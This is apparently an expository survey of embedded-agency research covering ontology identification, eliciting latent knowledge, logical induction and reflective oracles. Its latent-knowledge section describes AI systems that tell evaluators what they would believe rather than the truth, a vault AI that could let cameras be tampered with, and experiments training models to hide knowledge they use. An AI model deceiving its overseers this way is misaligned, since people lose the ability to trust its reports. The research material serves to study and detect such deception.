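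Demski and Garrabrant think that everything people value exists only in high-level models, and that this is why human values survive changes in physics. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric and later concluded that it was the motion of molecules. A parent who wanted her child to be warm had no reason to change that goal. But the agent that believed only in classical atoms had a goal defined at the bottom level of its model, which was the level that changed.

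Even so, people sometimes despair at physics, feeling that a universe of mere atoms has no room for love or persons. *Ontology identification* suggests that this is a human version of the same failure. Human desires attach to the brain's built-in way of representing other people, and a description in terms of atoms does not engage those desires.

High-level goals still need a connection to the lower levels. Someone who uses molecules to keep a child warm must know which motions of molecules count as warmth. The high level is also not always stable. Someone who has spent her life appeasing a river spirit, and then stops believing in spirits, cannot keep her goal by changing only the physics beneath it. Demski and Garrabrant say they would like an account of such cases too.

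This problem could arise well before an AI makes any discoveries in physics. According to the Arbital article, an agent will probably switch to a more efficient representation of diamonds much sooner than that. A routine that reads the old representation would then stop working, even though the agent's beliefs about physics hadn't changed.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Large neural networks have made this a practical problem, because their internal representations come from training rather than a programmer's design. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) approached it by asking how to train a model to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit for which they wrote, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

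Christiano and his co-authors describe an AI that operates a vault protecting a diamond. A neural network predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence that looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. The network predicted the video correctly, so it presumably has some representation of the theft. They want to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

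The natural way to train a reporter is to use cases that people understand well enough to answer correctly. But two reporters would do equally well on them:

- The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the network's model and expresses them in human terms. If the network represents what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

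The two reporters disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases. More data of the same sort does not help distinguish them, because both reporters give each training answer the same probability, so updating never changes the odds between them. If people make even one systematic labelling mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

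Christiano and colleagues tried to find a training method that would favour the translator. One idea was to penalize complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But as the predicting network grows, the simulator stays the same size, while the translator may have to connect human concepts to an ever larger and stranger model. At some point the penalty would favour the simulator. They found a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse work the network has already done. They found a possible failure here too, but could not rule out that a suitable set of training questions would prevent it.

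The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be possible. It hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022. ARC's later work approached the problem less directly. Its follow-up on mechanistic anomaly detection aims to tell whether the network predicts a safe diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault or because someone will tamper with the cameras. In June 2026, ARC described its research as a search for formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the purpose is to use such explanations to detect and correct misalignment, and he called the plan an ambitious bet.

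*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the difficulty with the two reporters precise in a theorem. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, and assumes an evaluator who is always right during training but wrong in some situation outside it. A training method that uses only behaviour, and has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. For example, a system that learns from correct labels to judge whether code works might later approve code with a flaw too subtle for the human engineer to notice. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent becomes a simulator.

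The first result shows only that such a method may fail. It does not rule out methods that inspect the agent's internal workings or favour one kind of agent over another. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not need to ask where the atoms are. They doubt that honesty is well defined for a question about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

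Experiments have been more encouraging, though on easier versions of the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites 2022 work by Collin Burns and others, who found, without using labels, directions in a language model's internal activations that track whether a statement is true. Alex Mallen and others trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), simple probes of the middle layers could often still recover the correct knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, for example that the user is a woman, while denying that they knew it. Writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue was the most effective way to extract the fact. Methods that examined the model's internals also helped, but less.

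*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and asking it in deployment to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model generalizing correctly to an evaluator that was absent from its training.

In the experiments with "Bob" and with secrets, the researchers knew the hidden fact and could state it in ordinary words. The results therefore show that a model can contain human-readable knowledge that it does not report, but not how to read knowledge that people have no words for.

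### Whether learned concepts make the problem easier

The diamond example was designed for a space of arbitrary programs, and a system that learns from human data may be much easier to interpret. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained on easy questions might learn direct translation because it is the most natural way to answer, and that large language models may reason mostly with human concepts. If so, the network already contains the concept of diamond, and researchers only have to find it.

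*Ontology identification* expresses a similar hope, that if hypotheses had to be written in a rich language of objects, causes and categories, the simplest good model of the world might contain diamond as one of its categories. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason for this hope. The hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to almost any learner, so people and AI systems should arrive at many of the same high-level concepts.

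Wentworth and David Lorell have developed a mathematical version under the name "natural latents". Its central argument can be illustrated with two pieces of the same stone, $X_1$ and $X_2$. One agent has a concept $C$, such as the crystal structure, that it can determine from either piece alone, so $C = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$. Another agent has a different model, with a variable $B$ that accounts for everything the pieces have in common, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $B$. Then $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are also independent given $B$, but they are always equal, which is possible only if $B$ fixes their value. $B$ therefore determines $C$, so the first agent's concept can be translated into the second agent's model.

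By 2025, they also had versions of the argument that work when its conditions hold only approximately. The argument assumes that both agents agree on the probabilities of what they can observe. It proves that a translation exists but does not show where to find it among a neural network's internal values. It applies to concepts that can be learned independently from many parts of the world, such as crystal structure, and this may not be true of everything people care about.

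Christiano and colleagues answer the optimistic view by pointing out that researchers recognize some of the computations inside language models but fail to recognize many others. They think models may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. For instance, a model might predict social events from principles that never mention what any individual wants. They worry most about messier differences, which people would not recognize as abstractions at all. Such a model could still use the word "diamond" correctly in conversation, because part of what it learned was to predict human speech. But people could not tell from its fluency whether it was reporting its own model of the world or simulating a human speaker.

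The optimists are probably right that diamonds are a poor guide to what is hard for a language model, since it has been trained on a great deal of text about them. There is much less evidence about plans and situations that people cannot follow, where the two kinds of reporter would give different answers. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

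## Uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes. For example, an agent can have a program's source code and still not know what the program will do, because it doesn't have time to run it. An embedded agent has the same problem with its whole world, which it is too small to compute even if its physics is correct. Demski and Garrabrant describe the open problem as how to combine logic with probability.

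Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, compare two ways of being unsure what a known computer program will output. The input may depend on a coin toss we did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, a calculation we have not done. Thinking alone can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty.

Probability theory covers uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Suppose the digit is a 7, and let φ be that statement. Since φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The laws of probability require $P(A) \le P(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$, so an ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. This property, called logical omniscience, means that a Bayesian gives probability 1 to every consequence of what it is certain of. Critics of probability theory have known about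 the problem since at least 1950, when I. J. Good wrote about it. One repair, which goes back to Ian Hacking in 1967, is to apply the inequality only after the reasoner has proved the implication, but this gives no rule for what to believe before then.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

One might still hope for a program that calculates a coherent probability for any sentence of arithmetic, meaning that the probabilities obey the usual laws and every theorem gets probability 1. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form due to Rosser, rules this out. According to the theorem, no program can list a consistent set of sentences that includes the basic axioms of arithmetic and settles every arithmetical question. A program for coherent probabilities would let us build such a list:

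1. Suppose that the program exists and gives each probability as an exact fraction.
2. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. For each one, calculate its probability given everything written down so far, and write down either the sentence or its negation, whichever is more probable.
3. The chosen sentence always has a conditional probability of at least one half, so the joint probability of everything on the list never reaches zero. The list therefore never contradicts itself or the axioms.
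4. Every theorem has probability 1, so it goes on the list. Every other sentence goes on the list too, or its negation does.
5. The list is consistent, complete and computable, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

A computable reasoner therefore has to start with incoherent beliefs and improve them. The obvious method is to begin with a computable prior that encodes little arithmetic and condition it on each theorem as it is proved, but the resulting beliefs may never converge.

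Suppose that the reasoner assigns a sentence $X$ probability 1/2, and that somebody who wants to lower that probability chooses which theorems it sees. They find a theorem $C$ that the reasoner considers only 50% likely if $X$ is true, and prove "if $X$, then $C$". Conditioning on this rules out the possibilities in which $X$ is true and $C$ is false, which halves the weight of $X$ and leaves the weight of not-$X$ unchanged. The probability of $X$ falls to 1/3, and another theorem of the same kind lowers it to 1/5. Theorems of the form "if not $X$, then $C$" raise it again. Every statement the reasoner sees is true, and the method works whether $X$ is true or false.

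There is always another suitable theorem. If the reasoner gave every theorem a probability above 50% on the supposition that $X$ is true, it would give every disprovable sentence less than 50%. A program could then use these probabilities to separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, and a result closely related to Gödel's theorem shows that no program can do this. In *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), which is on the reading list for *Embedded Agency*, Demski discusses a reasoner that is safe from this kind of manipulation.

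Solomonoff's prior does not help either. One could number the sentences of arithmetic and condition the prior on more of the axioms each day, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the joint probability of those axioms tends to zero, so the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved.

### Beliefs as prices

A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone whose degrees of belief break them. The bookmaker offers a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that the person considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. In the usual form of the argument, the bookmaker can know any logical fact, so only a reasoner who also knows every logical fact is safe. For example, anyone who offers even odds on the parity of a digit of π will lose to someone who has calculated the digit. Logical induction restricts the argument to bookmakers whose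 strategies are quick to compute.

The definition uses the following parts:

- A deductive process reveals more theorems every day. On day $n$, for instance, it might have revealed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.
- A market gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1 every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%.
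- A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy each day, saying how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The strategy must be a continuous function of the prices, and the time the trader takes to write it may grow only as a polynomial in $n$.
- A plausible world on day $n$ is any assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems revealed so far.

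Let $T_i$ be the trades on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and let $\mathbb{W}(T_i)$ be their value in world $\mathbb{W}$. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a computable market that no efficient trader exploits.

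Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk. After day 10, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds. The trader then gains 50 cents a day without end, so the market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that neither φ nor ψ is provable but "φ or ψ" is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process has proved "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would measure provability. An undecidable sentence and its negation would then both be worthless, although their probabilities should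 sum to 1.

The traders take the place of the programs in Solomonoff's theory, but they do not have to predict anything. One trader might only compare the price of each sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the other. This can make the market more consistent even though the trader does not use the meaning of the sentences.

### A market that learns

A small example shows how trading corrects a biased price. Each day the market sets a price on the claim that some new, very late digit of π is a 7. Nobody can predict these digits efficiently, and one in ten of them is a 7. To keep the example simple, each answer becomes known before the next day's trading. There are three traders, each with a budget of $1:

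- The buyer buys one share if the price is 6 cents or less and nothing if it is 8 cents or more.
- The seller sells one share if the price is 14 cents or more and nothing if it is 12 cents or less.
- The sceptic thinks that 7s hardly ever occur. It sells one share if the price is 4 cents or more and nothing if it is 2 cents or less.

In between, each trader's order changes in proportion to the price. The sceptic has the shortest program, so its orders get a weight of 1/4, and the other two traders' orders get 1/8 each. The market searches for a price at which the weighted orders cancel out.

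| Price | Buyer | Sceptic | Seller | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | buys 1 | none | none | buys 1/8 |
| 3 cents | buys 1 | sells 1/2 | none | 0 |
| 5 cents | buys 1 | sells 1 | none | sells 1/8 |
| 10 cents | none | sells 1 | none | sells 1/4 |

The price starts at 3 cents, so the buyer gets something worth 10 cents on average for much less. On most days the sceptic gains 1.5 cents from its half share, but it loses 48.5 cents when a 7 comes up, for an average loss of 3.5 cents a day. After three or four 7s, it has usually lost its dollar. The price then moves to somewhere between 8 and 12 cents, where neither of the remaining traders wants to trade. Traders with narrower margins would push it closer to 10 cents.

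The full construction does this for all sentences and all efficient traders at once. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stops each program when its time runs out. Trader number $k$ joins on day $k$, in copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, so that a good strategy can keep trading after early losses. The copy with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$, and the construction scales down its trades so that it cannot lose more than $b$ dollars in any plausible world. The sum of all the weighted orders is the strategy of one large trading firm.

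The market must then set prices at which the firm makes almost no profit. One can adjust any set of prices by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between 0 and 1. Because the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm trades nothing, except that it may buy shares for a full dollar or sell them for nothing, and neither can make a profit. A computer can search through fractions until it finds prices so close to these that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world, which keeps its total gain below $1.

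Suppose that some efficient trader exploited this market. A copy of it with a large enough budget would also make unlimited profits, and a fixed share of these would go to the firm. All the other copies together can cost the firm at most $2 in weighted losses, so the firm's profits would be unlimited too. Since the firm's profits never reach $1, no such trader exists.

### What follows from the criterion

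Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of these properties, computability and resistance to exploitation by any efficient trader, and proved that ten others follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader who could exploit the algorithm if it lacked the property being proved.

If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying shares at the low price and selling them at the high price. Every price must therefore converge. This holds for any computable order in which the theorems arrive, so a chosen series of true statements cannot keep a logical inductor's beliefs moving up and down forever.

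**Coherence in the limit.** The final prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem because no program can calculate the final prices. The algorithm calculates only each day's prices, which are not fully coherent.

**Timely learning.** Suppose that a program's output is always 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to confirm this for input $n$ is to run it, which takes 1 day for the first input, 10 for the second, 100 for the third and so on. For large $n$, a logical inductor gives the claim about input $n$ a probability near 1 by day $n$, long before the run would end. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these claims cheaply and waiting for the proofs. The inductor's probabilities for the three outputs will sum to almost 1 even if it has not identified the correct one. The theorem requires only that the claims be quick to write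 down. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who would have learned to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

If no efficient method can predict certain digits of π, a logical inductor gives each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7 until it can calculate them. Good probabilities can still look badly calibrated. Suppose claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all claims in a group are true or false together, depending on one unpredictable digit. A reasoner should give each claim a 50% probability, yet the fraction of claims so far that are true swings back and forth forever. In such cases, the calibration theorem guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

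**Open-mindedness.** If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its final price is strictly between 0 and 1, and the guaranteed distance from both ends is larger for simpler sentences. Researchers can use this to add observations to the theory, representing the agent's data with new symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ that the axioms don't constrain. The final prices then give every finite sequence of data at least a fixed fraction of its probability under Solomonoff's distribution. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors thus "perform universal empirical induction given enough time to think".

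Logical inductors can reason about their own prices without paradox. Consider the sentence "on day $n$, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents". It would be true and worth a dollar if the price were clearly below 80 cents, and worth nothing if the price were clearly above. For large $n$, the price on day $n$ gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will be on. The continuity rule makes this possible by excluding any trader who buys at every price below 80 cents and sells at every other price. Such a trader would leave the market without a stable price.

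Logical inductors have a property called self-trust. If an inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95%. The precise theorem uses a gradual threshold, because the inductor should not defer to its future self on self-referential sentences. For example, if the sentence is "I will give this sentence less than 50%", then supposing a future probability of exactly 50% makes the sentence false.

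For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to assign high probability at step $n$ to there being no proof of a contradiction shorter than $f(n)$ symbols. But even with its self-trust, it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because the axioms cannot prove this.

### Speed, dates and decisions

These theorems describe what happens eventually. Replacing all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zeros still leaves a logical inductor. The same is true of the first billion days, so the criterion alone does not guarantee good beliefs on any particular date. Conditional probabilities can also be absurd at first. Before the inductor has learned how "and" works, it might give 12% to "φ and ψ" and 1% to ψ. Dividing the first by the second would make φ 1,200% likely given ψ, but the definition caps the result at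 100%.

No program can compute, for every theorem, how long we must wait for its price to come within a given margin of $1. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide, for any sentence, whether it is provable, by searching for a proof while also looking for a day on which the price was too low for a theorem. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. This is impossible, since no program can decide provability.

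Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and do not intend it for practical use. The algorithm simulates a growing number of traders and finds prices by brute force. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is also unusable but shares its basic scheme with many practical methods for combining the advice of several predictors. Limiting the traders to less computing time would give a faster but less capable inductor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires, which is a serious gap for anyone applying the theory to a particular machine.

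Some of the 17 properties are unattainable. One is that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a general law should become certain of the law in the limit. Hutter and others proposed probabilities with this property in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate them. No computable method can have this property and also be coherent in the limit.

An agent using the algorithm also cannot direct its effort to a question it needs answered, such as whether a bridge will hold. It is also unclear how well logical inductors handle counterpossible questions, which ask what would follow if something provably false were true. For example, a mathematician can say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. An agent needs similar answers about actions it will not take, and the five-and-ten problem shows that a logical inductor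 may never correct a mistaken belief about those actions. Another open problem, listed by Demski and Garrabrant, is how to combine updateless decision theory, which was designed for a Bayesian agent, with logical uncertainty.

### How much of the 2015 problem this solves

Soares concluded in 2015 that an embedded agent must reason about worlds it cannot compute. Logical induction shows that this is possible in principle, since a computable procedure can have sensible beliefs about programs that would take too long for it to run, including itself. It also does not need a complete hypothesis about anything, because each trader can contribute one small pattern, whereas Solomonoff's agent relies on a single program that reproduces all its data.

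Soares's other questions remain open. The theory does not specify which worlds contain the agent, how to score a predictor that can cover its own camera, or how to weigh the different places where an observer might be. It also does not fully avoid the size problem. The traders must be efficient, but the algorithm that keeps them from exploiting the market takes far longer to run and needs more computing power every day, which an agent on a fixed machine cannot supply.

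In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld (2023) proposes a criterion for an agent's choices, whereas logical induction covers only its beliefs. The agent faces one decision after another, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. Roughly, it must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that reliably deliver the high rewards they predict. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, such an agent would keep testing the hypothesis that the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars, so a false belief that it is worth nothing could not survive forever by keeping the agent from taking the bill. But these tests are a form of exploration, with its usual dangers, and the guarantee concerns only the long run, as it does for logical inductors.

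*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further negative results about computable inductive logics. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests using logical induction when one program has to predict another. A program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate either finds a proof in time or does not. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation and revise it as the search continues.

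## Reasoning about other reasoners of equal power

If a navigation app forecasts that the northern road into town will be clear, every driver takes it and it jams. If the app forecasts a jam, every driver takes the southern road and the northern one stays clear. Neither forecast can come true, because drivers respond to the forecast. A forecast that half the drivers will take each road can come true if that split makes both roads equally fast, so that nobody has a reason to switch.

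An embedded agent's beliefs are part of the world they describe, and this causes the most trouble when the world contains other agents that predict equally well. Suppose Anna and Ben play rock-paper-scissors and each can predict the other perfectly. If Anna plays rock, Ben foresees it and plays paper. But Anna foresees the paper and plays scissors, so she does not play rock. Starting from paper or scissors leads to the same contradiction.

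Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players choose probabilities. If Anna and Ben each play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time, neither can gain by changing. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. But in *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) object that classical game theory treats players as special. It has to list the players when describing a game, although in the real world they are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are. An embedded agent should be able to treat other players as an ordinary part of its environment.

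The obvious approach is to model the players as programs that have unlimited computing power and know each other's code, but it fails if each program predicts its opponent by running the opponent's code. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Giving each program a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will finish, does not help, because the opponent then has an oracle too and is no longer an ordinary program.

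### The grain of truth problem

Players who meet repeatedly might learn to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who repeat a game forever eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This "grain of truth" condition amounts to realizability for a world that contains other players. The condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its own prior, and the other players' priors have to cover that strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players whose priors cover the class.

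*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example using a class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain turn, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One of them never defects first. A player who believes its opponent uses one of these strategies should cooperate until it expects the opponent to defect soon, and then defect forever. This best reply is also in the class, so two such players have a grain of truth.

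Adding a single strategy to the class can break this property. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates on the first turn and then copies the opponent's last move. If we add it, a player who has defected first may want to try cooperating again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. But no strategy in the class defects first and later returns to cooperating, so the class no longer contains the best reply.

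*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy may start a series of additions that never ends. Once Ben's beliefs cover Anna's new strategy, his own best strategy may change to one that Anna's beliefs do not cover. Adding that one to her beliefs may change her best strategy again. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class of strategies that already contains every strategy that is best given beliefs over that class.

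AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute what AIXI does, so they do not include a world that contains a second AIXI. A more powerful agent could consider worlds that contain AIXI, but for the same reason its hypotheses would normally leave out worlds that contain its own equal. A Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, as Leike and colleagues put it, but it cannot be when the environment contains its equal.

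### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The programs can also flip coins, so their output may be random. A query consists of a program $M$ and a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1, and it asks roughly whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability greater than $p$. If $M$ always finishes and returns either 0 or 1, the oracle $O$ has to satisfy

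$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0$$

where $M^O$ is the program running with access to the oracle. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose between them at random.

This freedom protects the oracle from a version of the liar paradox. Let $L$ be a program that asks the oracle whether $L$ returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and returns the opposite of the answer. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, $L$ returns 1 with probability $1-q$.

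- If $q$ is less than 1/2, $L$ returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so $q = 1$, which is a contradiction.
- If $q$ is greater than 1/2, $L$ returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so $q = 0$, which is also a contradiction.
- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, $L$ returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. If $L$ asked about a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would require $L$ to return 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3.

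Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can consistently answer every query about every program. They consider tables that list the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query. A table determines how all the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers would be correct. A reflective oracle is a table that is correct for the behaviour it produces. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The proof requires that the oracle be allowed to randomize, because otherwise the correct answer would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and there might be no consistent table. Similarly, logical inductors avoid paradox about their own prices because their traders' trades must vary continuously with prices.

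The definition also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose $M$ returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and never finishes with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 0.3 and 0 for every threshold above 0.5, but the rules do not determine its answers in between. In effect, it can divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion.

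### Making a choice with one question

An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to pick the better one. Let $W(a)$ be a program that describes what happens if the agent takes action $a$, and let $u$ give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The agent $A$ asks the oracle about a comparison program $E$:

$$E = \text{flip}\!\left(\frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}\right), \qquad A = O(E, 1/2)$$

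Here $\text{flip}(x)$ returns 1 with probability $x$ and 0 otherwise. The program $E$ returns 1 with probability greater than 0.5 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. For example, if action 0 brings \$20 and action 1 brings \$15, with utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, then $E$ returns 1 with probability 0.4. The oracle must answer 0, so the agent takes the \$20. The agent never runs $E$, so there is no infinite loop even if $W$ contains other agents reasoning about this one.

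In matching pennies, let $s$ be the probability that the first player, who wants a match, plays heads, and $t$ the probability that the second player does. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. For the first player, heads is worth $t$ and tails $1-t$, so the comparison program favours heads with probability $(t-(1-t)+1)/2 = t$. The second player's comparison program favours heads with probability $1-s$.

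If $t$ is above 1/2, the oracle makes the first player always choose heads, so $s = 1$. It must then make the other player always choose tails, so $t = 0$, which is a contradiction. A value of $t$ below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so $t$ must be 1/2. For similar reasons, $s$ must be 1/2. Both players end up flipping fair coins, although their programs randomize only through the oracle's answers.

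Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies its conditions on their queries. They also show that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. So when a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Some reflective oracles make both drivers keep left and others make both keep right, but the drivers can rely on choosing the same side only if they consult the same oracle.

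This construction does not solve the problem of counterfactuals, because someone has to supply the program $W$, which describes what would happen if the agent took the action it rejects. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory to specify $W$, so two copies of the agent defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### AIXI as one of its own hypotheses

In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extended this approach from single decisions to Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Reflective AIXI considers programs that can consult a reflective oracle, not just ordinary programs. Solving the grain of truth problem requires that a program with the same oracle be able to compute both the agent's predictions and its choices.

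The predictions are a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses. Some hypotheses stop printing, which is the obstacle for ordinary Solomonoff induction. The oracle assigns their missing probability to one output or another, and does so consistently whenever one program makes predictions about another. The completed mixture is then itself one of the hypotheses.

Choosing an action had been a problem because a computer cannot establish that two of AIXI's actions are exactly tied. Reflective AIXI uses the oracle to compare their values. The oracle must identify the better action if there is one, and may give any answer if they are tied, since both are then equally good.

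Leike and colleagues proved that their class contains every computable strategy and that, for a broad range of priors over the class, including a version of Solomonoff's, it also contains a best strategy. A reflective AIXI can therefore assign positive probability to a world that contains other reflective AIXIs, each of which assigns positive probability to a world that contains the first.

### How far the oracle is from computable

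No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, but Leike and colleagues show that one of these oracles is limit computable, as Solomonoff's predictions are. A program can keep improving its guess at each answer's probability, though we never know how close the current guess is.

Their program lists all possible queries and builds a table of provisional answers. At stage $k$, the table covers the first $k$ queries, and each probability in it is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The program runs the machines in those queries for up to $k$ steps, using the table in place of the oracle. If the results already contradict the table, it rejects the table. Otherwise it adds another query and makes the existing probabilities more precise. If every extension fails, it goes back and tries a different table.

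Each table has only finitely many extensions, and a reflective oracle exists, so at least one sequence of tables never fails. The program therefore returns to any given stage only finitely many times, though an answer that has survived a million stages might still be wrong.

Although the oracle answers questions about what programs return, it need not solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. To test a program $P$, we can write another program that runs $P$ and returns 1 if $P$ finishes, and ask the oracle about it with a threshold of one half. If $P$ finishes, the oracle must answer 1. But if $P$ runs forever, the oracle may give any answer, including 1, so we cannot conclude from a 1 that $P$ finishes.

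Leike and colleagues prove that no question to their limit-computable oracle would let programs decide halting. Suppose one did. A program $D$ could then repeatedly check whether the guesses for a particular answer will ever again change by more than a small amount, and stop once they will not. This would let $D$ calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about $D$ itself. We can write $D$ to return 0 if this probability is high and 1 if it is low.

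$D$'s output is not random, so the oracle must answer the query about it with certainty. An accuracy of one third is enough for $D$ to distinguish a certain 1 from a certain 0, so $D$ always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. This is a contradiction, so programs cannot use the oracle to decide halting. The earlier program $L$ causes no contradiction because it receives only a single random answer, not the probability behind it.

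### Learning to play an unknown game

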